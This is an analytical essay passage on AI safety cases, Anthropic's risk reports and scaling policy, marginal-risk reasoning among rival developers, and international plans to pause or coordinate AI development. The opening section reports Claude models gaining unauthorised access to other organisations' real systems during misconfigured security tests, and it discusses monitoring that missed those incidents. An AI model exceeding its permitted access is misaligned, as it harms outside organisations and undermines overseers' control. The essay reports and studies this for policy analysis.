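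A different outside partner was responsible for another false premise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's test environments were misconfigured and connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in transcripts which that search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

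The claim "the test has no internet access" depended on someone blocking access correctly, even though it sounds like a fact about the environment. Someone else could have checked that work. The false claim also affected what the models knew about the consequences of their actions, so the tests were less safe and harder to interpret.

### What the August report relies on

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument about misaligned models in eight numbered claims, which are worded less confidently where Anthropic has less control. For most threats arising from use inside the company, Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated". For use by outsiders, it claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", although it considers such harm less likely to arise there in the first place.

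thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, welcomes the disclosures but doubts several claims. One of the company's reasons for confidence is that its monitoring would reveal a model behaving badly. The commentary objects that Anthropic did not notice the incidents in the security tests until events at OpenAI prompted a search of old transcripts. It also disputes the claim that the company has considered enough threats. Having an answer to eight listed threats is weak evidence about a ninth, since Anthropic designed its answers with those eight in mind. The contractors support this objection, because the February report's list of exemptions was careful and still missed about 50,000 people.

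Some premises look like findings about a model but partly depend on the company's own definitions. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for models that could help people produce new chemical or biological weapons, saying that the new wording better matched the threat. As The Next Web reports, the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, and the new one covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report concludes that Anthropic's models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be sensible, but the claim that a model is below the threshold depends on where the company sets the threshold as well as on what the model can do.

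### Outside reviews and ratings

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR published two versions of that review, the second of which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommends reading the original.

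METR had extensive access to non-public information when it reviewed Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A company can't choose what an independent reviewer concludes, but it can influence what the reviewer sees and publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps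 choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review, but it did not request one for the August report. The claim that outsiders can review a report therefore supports a safety case less than the claim that they have reviewed it with the access they needed.

Ratings give broader but less direct evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

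Some of the findings are relevant to how clearly a company states its assumptions about other people, although these scores do not measure that. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified, which might reveal a group of contractors they had overlooked. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often promise to develop a safeguard later instead of specifying it, and that several measure their risk against that of competitors, which makes their claims depend on those competitors too.

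The scores are based on written policies, which may differ from what companies do, and they reflect whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. They also predate the 2026 risk reports. SaferAI, which produced the ratings, also took part in the review of DeepMind's case, so the two assessments are not entirely independent.

### A check for each premise

We can expose these dependencies by asking who makes each premise true, what evidence shows that they will, and what happens if they do not. The table applies these questions to premises from the cases above. Its entries under evidence and consequences include measures that a developer could take as well as ones that the companies have taken.

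| Premise | Who makes it true | Evidence that would support it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots quickly counter an unwanted push | Pilots, with training from airlines | Simulator tests with every alert the failure would cause | The software limits the push, so a slow reaction is survivable |
| Customers keep monitoring on | Customers | The share of misuse, not just of customers, that the software covers | The developer learns that it is off and limits risky features |
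| Staff catch a model's harmful changes | The people assigned to check its work | How many known faults they catch at their normal workload | The company releases changes in stages and can reverse them |
| Contractors with unfiltered access are trustworthy | Outside vendors | Audits of the vendors' screening | Separate logs let the developer find misuse |
| Non-experts need help for months | Nobody, because it is a fact about the task | Longer trials on safe substitute tasks | Classifiers also block brief requests |
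| The next model lacks a dangerous ability | The developer, through training | New tests of that model | The case expires and the developer delays deployment |

If the developer controls whether a premise is true, the premise should become a commitment with a date and a responsible person. If someone else controls it, the developer should forecast what they will do, using evidence gathered under the conditions the developer will create. If nobody controls it, the developer should investigate whether it is true, because a commitment cannot make it true.

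Backups matter most when a safety case depends on many premises about people the developer does not control. Suppose a claim that no harm will occur needs four such premises, each with an independent 90 percent chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If a backup prevents harm in 80 percent of the cases where at least one premise fails, the chance of avoiding harm rises to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.8, or about 93 percent.

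That calculation works only if the backup and the premise don't fail for the same reason. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off alerts that made it harder for pilots to respond. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, one setting turned off both the classifiers and the logs that would have shown the classifiers were off.

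## What can one AI company promise when the risk depends on its rivals?

An AI company decides what to do with its own models, but the total risk from AI also depends on what other developers release. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for its February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. Until then, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable and to pause if it couldn't. It now promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

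The company could keep its old promise, because a developer can always stop. But whether stopping would make the world safer depends on how rivals respond.

### The promise before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The policy matched thresholds for dangerous abilities to increasingly strict safeguards. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and against theft by criminals and most other attackers.

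If Anthropic couldn't introduce these protections at once, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete it. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. The company thought it would rarely need to go beyond interim measures.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces an exception to the promise through the policy's earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent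 protections. The promise was never unconditional, but many people thought it was, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a table with three columns. The left column lists thresholds, the middle one what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do, and the right one what it recommends for every leading developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps this structure. It was still the current version in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, examined how Anthropic was applying it. Two of the rows, shortened, show how the columns differ:

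| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models for dangerous tendencies, and publish the findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers, nor malicious insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

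In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself. In the second, it expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

The middle column contains work that needs no cooperation from rivals. One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. But when it set the goal, it could choose only to attempt the project, and it had "moderate confidence" of success because the research might have failed.

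The right column also depends on other developers, though less obviously. How much security a company needs depends on who might steal its models. Anthropic notes that developers bound by a credible shared safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats, so an agreement could reduce the security each needs.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy adds promises that apply only if competitors are in a certain position. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which cross the threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

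| What Anthropic believes | What it promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
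| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These are rules for responding to events, like the Safety Valve strategy in the RAND study. Anthropic can keep them because it controls its response, even though it doesn't control the events that trigger it.

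The table omits an important case, in which several companies have highly capable models and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, which is close to the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. The second row no longer applies if even one competitor is careless or has safeguards that nobody can verify. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

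Zinner reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the automated-research threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model had not met the threshold. METR had calculated from the unredacted August risk report that the pace had already risen by a factor of 1.97. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give dates, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic will "imminently" have a highly capable model.

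In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made some safeguards depend on what other developers do. OpenAI could relax a requirement after confirming that a rival had released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether those developers adopted them too.

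OpenAI's clause starts from a high standard that the company may lower, as Anthropic's policy did before 2026. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and raises it if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters most when nobody knows much about the rivals, because a company that must have strong evidence before it changes its safeguards will then keep the standard it started with.

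### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic mainly argues that if one cautious developer stops while others continue, the world may become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

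Anthropic's other reasons come from its experience with the thresholds. Its announcement of the new version says it had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models reached a point where the company could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but couldn't show that it was high either. A pause based on such evidence might have convinced few people, and governments were moving slowly.

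The company also came to think it might be unable to introduce some of the stricter safeguards alone. RAND has described its highest standard for protecting models from theft, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and rely on the exception, or drop it and explain why. Relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They disliked the new policy at first, but came to prefer dropping the promise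 openly to keeping one the company would not follow.

### Did the old promise overstate the company's control?

Anthropic's promise concerned its own models and amounted to "introduce adequate safeguards or stop". The company couldn't be sure that its safeguards would be ready in time, but it could always stop. Keeping the promise required something outside its control only if we assume it had to keep up with its rivals. A promise to keep the world's risk low would have been different, because no single company can do that.

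Anthropic now writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. "Cannot" here covers both steps that no company is able to take, such as adopting a security standard that nobody yet knows how to meet, and steps that any company could take but may have good reasons not to, such as delaying its own model.

The same ambiguity appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. A company can pause its own work even if it can't make the whole field pause.

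In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development when it saw fit, and it has temporarily held back models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that the company had kept its Mythos model back for four months. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports another delay, announced on November 30, which Amodei may extend in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says that the pause applies to general release. Delaying a release sacrifices less than stopping training, so these cases don't show that Anthropic could sustain a long pause, but they do show that it can delay releases despite the competitive disadvantage.

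Critics can therefore fairly object that the new policy sometimes presents a choice as a constraint. That alone doesn't make the choice wrong, but critics have other arguments that it was. Williams and Freund point out that the promise to pause made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, and might have prompted others to solve the collective action problem. Some critics also argue that companies are partly responsible for creating political will. If a leading developer told the public that a pause was possible and desirable, governments might take the idea more seriously. On this view, Anthropic understated its control by treating the political climate as fixed.

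thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because little in it seems likely to stop Anthropic from doing what it already thinks best. The old policy had a similar weakness, since the company could revise it, and did. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely. They suggest promises that would not depend on rivals at all, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals or board approval before the release of especially capable models.

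The dispute depends largely on whether rivals would respond to restraint, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so since 2023. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. These examples suggest that rivals copy measures that require little sacrifice or help them hire. Giving up a lead is a much larger sacrifice, so rivals might copy Anthropic's safeguards without joining it in a pause.

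### Three firms that each add a little

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. Anthropic may use it to justify going ahead even when the risk from the industry as a whole is high. The company must then publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the role marginal risk played in its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that role is major, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

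An example shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI is 1 percent, and firms A, B and C take turns releasing models. Each release adds 0.5 percentage points. Each firm takes the others' releases as given and goes ahead if its own adds no more than 0.5 points to the existing risk.

The chance is 2.5 percent after one release each and 4 percent after two each. Every release satisfied the rule, but the risk has quadrupled. A fixed limit of 2 percent would have stopped the firms after two releases, but the marginal rule never stops them because each release becomes part of the starting point for the next. When A releases its second model, it even counts the risk from its first as risk that exists anyway.

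The firms' separate estimates can also leave out most of the risk they create together. Suppose instead that attackers need only one poorly guarded model. The risk is 1 percent if no firm releases such a model, 5 percent if one does, 5.5 percent if two do and 6 percent if all three do. Once all three have done so, each can truthfully claim that it adds only 0.5 percentage points, given the other two releases. These claims add up to 1.5 points, but together the firms have added 5. The case for an agreement is that one firm holding back alone would reduce the risk only from 6 to 5.5 percent, whereas all three holding back could return it to 1 percent.

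### When a release changes what rivals do

Marginal reasoning is sound if the other releases will happen whatever the firm does. For example, a rival may already have published an equally capable model that anyone can download and nobody can recall. Anthropic's definition sensibly refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But a rival's future release is not unavoidable if the firm's own release makes it more likely, and Anthropic doesn't explicitly require itself to disclose an estimate of this effect.

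Return to the first example, at the point where A is deciding on its first model. Suppose B and C will each release a model with probability 0.9 if A does, but only 0.5 if A waits. A's release then adds this much to the risk, on average:

0.5 + 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.9 points

This is more than A's rule allows, so A should wait. A firm that counts only its own 0.5 points understates its control over the risk. It may be right that its rivals will probably release their models, but it overlooks how much that probability depends on its own decision. In the earlier notation, it uses P(e) where it needs P(e | a).

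Rivals' responses can also favour a release. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can raise the others' safety standards. Suppose A's example leads B and C to improve their safeguards, so that each of their releases adds 0.2 points instead of 0.5. If A releases its model, the three firms add an average of 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.86 points. If A waits and sets no example, B and C add an average of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The release therefore adds a net 0.36 points, less than the 0.5 from A's model alone. Counting only the acceleration would give 0.9, and counting only the better safeguards would give 0.2.

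The result also depends on which options A considers. If A could set the same example by publishing its safeguards while holding back the model, B and C would add only 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 points. Releasing the model adds 0.66 points compared with that option. Amodei would reply that a company has less influence when it isn't in the lead. That is plausible, but his evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting.

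The probabilities here are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Anthropic will see what its rivals do during its six-week delay, but not what they would have done if it had gone ahead.

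## Who is the “we” in proposals for AI policy?

Nobody can carry out the proposal "we should pause AI" everywhere just by deciding to. A company can pause only its own work, and a government can stop only the developers within its reach. "We should race carefully" has the same problem, because a government can fund its own developers but can't decide that they will stay ahead or that its rivals will let them. In both sentences, "we" may overstate the speaker's control by standing for a group that has never made a decision together. People make the opposite error when they call a race inevitable while helping to cause it.

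### Offers and agreements

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to pause or race. The hypothetical values below are for A, and B's are symmetric.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 80 | 10 |
| A races | 90 | 30 |

A chooses the row and B chooses the column, so neither can choose a cell alone. Someone who says "we should pause" is comparing the top left cell (80) with the bottom right one (30), but neither government can choose between those two. Someone who says "we should win the race" is picking the bottom left cell, which A can reach only if B holds back. With these values, A does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 30.

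A can also offer to pause if B pauses too and lets inspectors check. Making the offer is one of A's options, but reaching an agreement is not, because that also depends on B. Suppose B will race if there is no deal, and that a refused offer leaves A 2 points worse off because of lost time. If B accepts with probability *p*, the offer is worth 80*p* + 28(1 − *p*), which is more than 30 whenever *p* is above about 4 percent. A may also be able to raise *p*, for example by developing inspection methods that B would trust. Raising it from 10 to 30 percent increases the value of the offer from 33.2 to 43.6.

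Sabien's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options* uses the term "fabricated option" for a choice that people only imagine they have. The option may be entirely made up, or it may be a real action that someone expects unrealistic results from, such as a parent who believes that banning a child's friendship will end it without harming the parent's own relationship with the child. Either kind makes the real alternatives look worse than they should, because people compare them with something they can't have. A government might reject a workable but imperfect deal because it is worse than a perfect global pause or a quick and safe victory.

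Sabien says people can often find or create options beyond those in front of them, but these "can't be willed into being by sheer stubborn fiat". Sabien also advises treating the label "fabricated" as a hypothesis to check, which is sensible, since anyone can apply it to an opponent's plan.

### A government as many decision makers

The table treats each country as one person. The political scientist Graham Allison made the classic criticism of this in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969). Analysts usually explain what a state does as the choice of a single mind pursuing a goal. Allison argued that a state's action may instead be what large organisations produce by following their routines, or the result of bargaining among officials who want different things. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba in secret, but the crews then built the launch sites in their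 standard layout and without camouflage, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. This makes little sense as one planner's decision, but it is what one would expect of crews following their usual routines.

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went wrong in a similar way. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift export controls. The statement "the US and China discussed AI" is true but omits that the two sides came to discuss different things.

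Writers on AI strategy often acknowledge this problem and then set it aside. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that different Chinese institutions may act differently, but assumes that China as a whole will approximate either racing or not racing. That assumption may be good enough for forecasting how much computing power China will buy, but it is less useful to someone negotiating a deal, who needs to know which ministries and companies would have to carry out the deal.

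The criticism can go too far. Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, replied to Allison in 1972 that presidents choose many of the officials who supposedly constrain them, and that blaming the bureaucracy lets leaders escape responsibility for their decisions. A president who says that "Washington" would never accept an AI agreement may be describing a real obstacle in Congress or presenting their own choice as a prediction.

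### What four plans require

Several detailed plans from 2025 and 2026 are more specific than "we should" about who must act. Readers can compare them by whom they address, what those people can do alone, what they need from others, and what happens if the others refuse.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than people would likely cause human extinction. A coalition led by the US and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The coalition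 would also restrict research into better AI methods.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has no actor to carry it out, because the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, and that a pause by the US and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years. They therefore list steps that governments could take now, such as tracking chips, setting up hotlines and developing inspection methods, and sketch a six-stage path from a joint declaration to the full agreement and beyond.

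If a country refuses to stop, the draft treaty allows sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on AI facilities. These measures are more convincing against small countries than against the US and China. A surprise inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are those two countries, so on a plain reading either could block an inspection of itself. Each would also gather its own intelligence, but acting on it by striking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. The coalition can enforce the halt against other countries only while both the US and China want it.

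An earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), is more cautious about what any government can bring about. It describes four ways the world might go: a coordinated halt, an American national project, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. It also lists questions researchers would need to answer, such as whether countries could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines, where others could not monitor or disable them.

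*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its plan on that standoff. It addresses states, and rejects two popular proposals because each relies on rivals behaving conveniently. A voluntary moratorium depends on great powers giving up abilities their militaries want, with no way to check that the others have done so. An American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence depends on China waiting while the US gains permanent dominance or loses control of its AI.

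Hendrycks and colleagues' alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state deters rivals from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. A state can prepare cyberattacks, protect its chips and build factories without anyone's permission. But deterrence also requires rivals to notice the threat, believe it and hold back instead of striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers, but they also list steps those powers should take to keep it stable, including making data centres more transparent and placing them far from cities. Some of those steps are up to a state's rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that if developers make their projects very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

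The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A, a deal in which the US and China slow down together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The group calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become decisive.

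The scenario is unusual in treating America's actions as choices and other countries' actions as things to forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed some of the scenario's text, America makes only good decisions "by narrative fiat", while other countries must behave believably and try to thwart America when that suits them. This is a reasonable way to advise the American government, because it describes what would follow if the government took the advice. But it misleads readers who forget that "America" here includes Congress, voters, companies and three or four future presidents, none of whom today's president controls.

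Marsh's guest post for the same group, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, explains where Plan A comes from. The letters A to D indicate how many of the important people are committed. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments cooperate. In Plan B, only the American government is committed, and it builds a lead of at least a year and uses it for safety research. In Plan C, a leading company does something similar with little government help. In Plan D, the companies race and only a handful of employees work on the danger. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the same letters in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), but sorts the plans by the amount of political will.

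This scheme avoids a good deal of confusion if people remember that the letters mostly describe circumstances. An employee in a Plan D world can't choose Plan A, but can choose what to work on and can perhaps make Plan A a little more likely. Marsh rates Plan A the least likely of the four and C or D the most likely.

Marsh makes one mistake, listing the leading actor's options as racing, sabotaging those behind, or making a deal with them. The leader can offer a deal, but the others have to accept it. Marsh avoids this mistake in the rest of the post, recommending two steps the US could take before China agreed to anything. The US would start a registry of AI chips, using its own intelligence agencies and legal powers, and prepare equipment that would let data centres run existing models but not train new ones.

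| Plan | Who must act | What they can do alone | What they need from others | If others refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | The US and China, then nearly every country | Track chips, develop inspections | Both leaders stop, and others join | Sanctions, then sabotage or strikes |
| Deterrence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Rival powers | Prepare sabotage, secure chips | Rivals believe the threat and don't escalate | Carry out the threat |
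| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The US, then China | Locate chips, prepare data centres | China accepts inspection, and both keep agreeing on limits | Fall back on B, C or D |
| Plan B (Marsh) | The US government | Help its developers build a lead | Companies cooperate, and rivals neither catch up nor attack | Sabotage rivals' projects |

The last column matters because each plan depends on several people agreeing. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues that planners should say what they will do if a condition fails, instead of listing conditions that must all hold. Plan A has fallbacks, but they are less detailed than the main plan. The fallback for the halt, deterrence and Plan B is some form of attack, so a reader who likes the first part of one of these plans should also ask whether the government would carry out the attack.

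### Objections to the deal

Critics of Plan A have focused on whether the other party would agree. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would be least willing to grant. A deal that preserved America's lead would be easier for Washington to accept but less attractive to Beijing. This objection is stronger than general distrust because better inspections would not remove it.

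Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, considers what would happen after both sides had signed. They would be a "we" on paper, and each could cripple the other's computing power, but the plan gives them no procedure for settling disputes about which research is too dangerous. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. The critique also objects that readers can't tell which of the joint body's wise decisions are forecasts and which are hopes.

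One of the plan's authors replied that even a deal with so little structure would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better one. On whether China would want a deal, he said that whichever country was falling behind would have more reason to want one. That is plausible, but the leading country would then have less reason, so the missing participant may be whichever country is ahead.

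Opponents can make the same mistake as supporters. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi paraphrases the two most common objections as "America would never do it" and "China would never do it". Both are forecasts, and they need evidence as much as the claim that the two countries would agree. People who prefer racing also need to explain what their rivals would do. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo defends Plan A as the least bad plan he knows of. Because that is a comparison, a critic can answer it only by examining another plan just as closely.

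### When is a race inevitable?

A rival's decision to race may depend on one's own, as with AI companies' releases, although people who say that a race is inevitable usually mean that rivals will race whatever anyone else does. In the example with countries A and B, suppose that B watches A before deciding, and would race with 90 percent probability if A raced. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 = 36 to A.

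If a pause by A would lower the probability that B races to 40 percent, pausing is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52, and A should pause. If it would lower the probability only to 70 percent, pausing is worth 31, and A should still race. So A's influence on B has to be large enough to make pausing the better choice, and A can find out whether it is large enough only by estimating how B would respond.

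Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, made the best-known case for asking who "we" are in AI policy proposals in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She questioned claims that "we" would lose to "the other side", because concerned researchers are not the US government and need not plan as though they were. She also argued that many people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down without examining the idea. Societies have held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear energy and human genetic modification, and slowing AI does not require a worldwide ban, since people can also decline to speed it up or move to other research.

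Grace also questioned whether the situation is an arms race. If the winner would probably lose control of its AI, winning is worth much less. Suppose this risk lowers the value of racing in the table from 90 to 60 if B pauses, and from 30 to 5 if B races. Pausing is then better for A whatever B does, even if A can't influence B. Whether a government should race therefore depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is, and people who agree about China may still disagree about the danger.

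Talk of an AI race can also help to start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI as one. Such talk can make governments fear falling behind and leave less room for discussing safety, even if their rivals were not racing when the talk began. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much such talk changes what governments do.

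Some evidence suggests that the two sides describe the competition differently. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that Xi Jinping has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI but has not spoken of a war to be won or lost. It also reports that human-level AI is less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers. China is certainly competing, since its plans call AI a new focus of international competition, but American officials may be wrong to assume that it is racing to build superintelligence.

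The atomic bomb shows how one country's success can change another's aims. Gwern argues in *winning arms races* that by getting the bomb, the US ensured that others would want one too, and that it had no acceptable plan for keeping its monopoly. The Soviet Union already had a small bomb programme, but Stalin greatly expanded it after Hiroshima.

A similar mistake occurs in AI research. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of designing AI systems as if the world would not react to them. Systems designed this way treat other agents as patterns to predict, rather than as people and programs that will adapt. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder a system exploits past patterns, the faster others change their behaviour, which makes those patterns useless. A strategist who plans around a rival's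 past behaviour runs the same risk.

The best reply is that some constraints are real, and a government that ignores them will overstate its control. An American pause would not by itself stop Chinese companies, which could probably catch up within months. Progress in research is another constraint. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If research continued at that pace, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to less than one chip (16/27) after three years. No agreement between governments about large data centres could hold for long under those conditions, so the proposed halt also restricts research.

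Even so, decisions made now affect how tight these constraints become. Marsh notes that a deal gets harder to verify as the world accumulates chips and China makes more of its own. If a government calls a deal impossible and waits, the delay may make a deal impossible.

### The talks and the Paris Call

Events in late 2026 show which of these choices governments and companies could make. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that, after a summit that month, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two leaders could set these up between them. Two months earlier, Axios' *First look* (2026) had described Plan A's call for a deal between all major powers. The announcement is evidence against the claim that China would never talk, but agreeing to talk is far easier than accepting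 inspectors.

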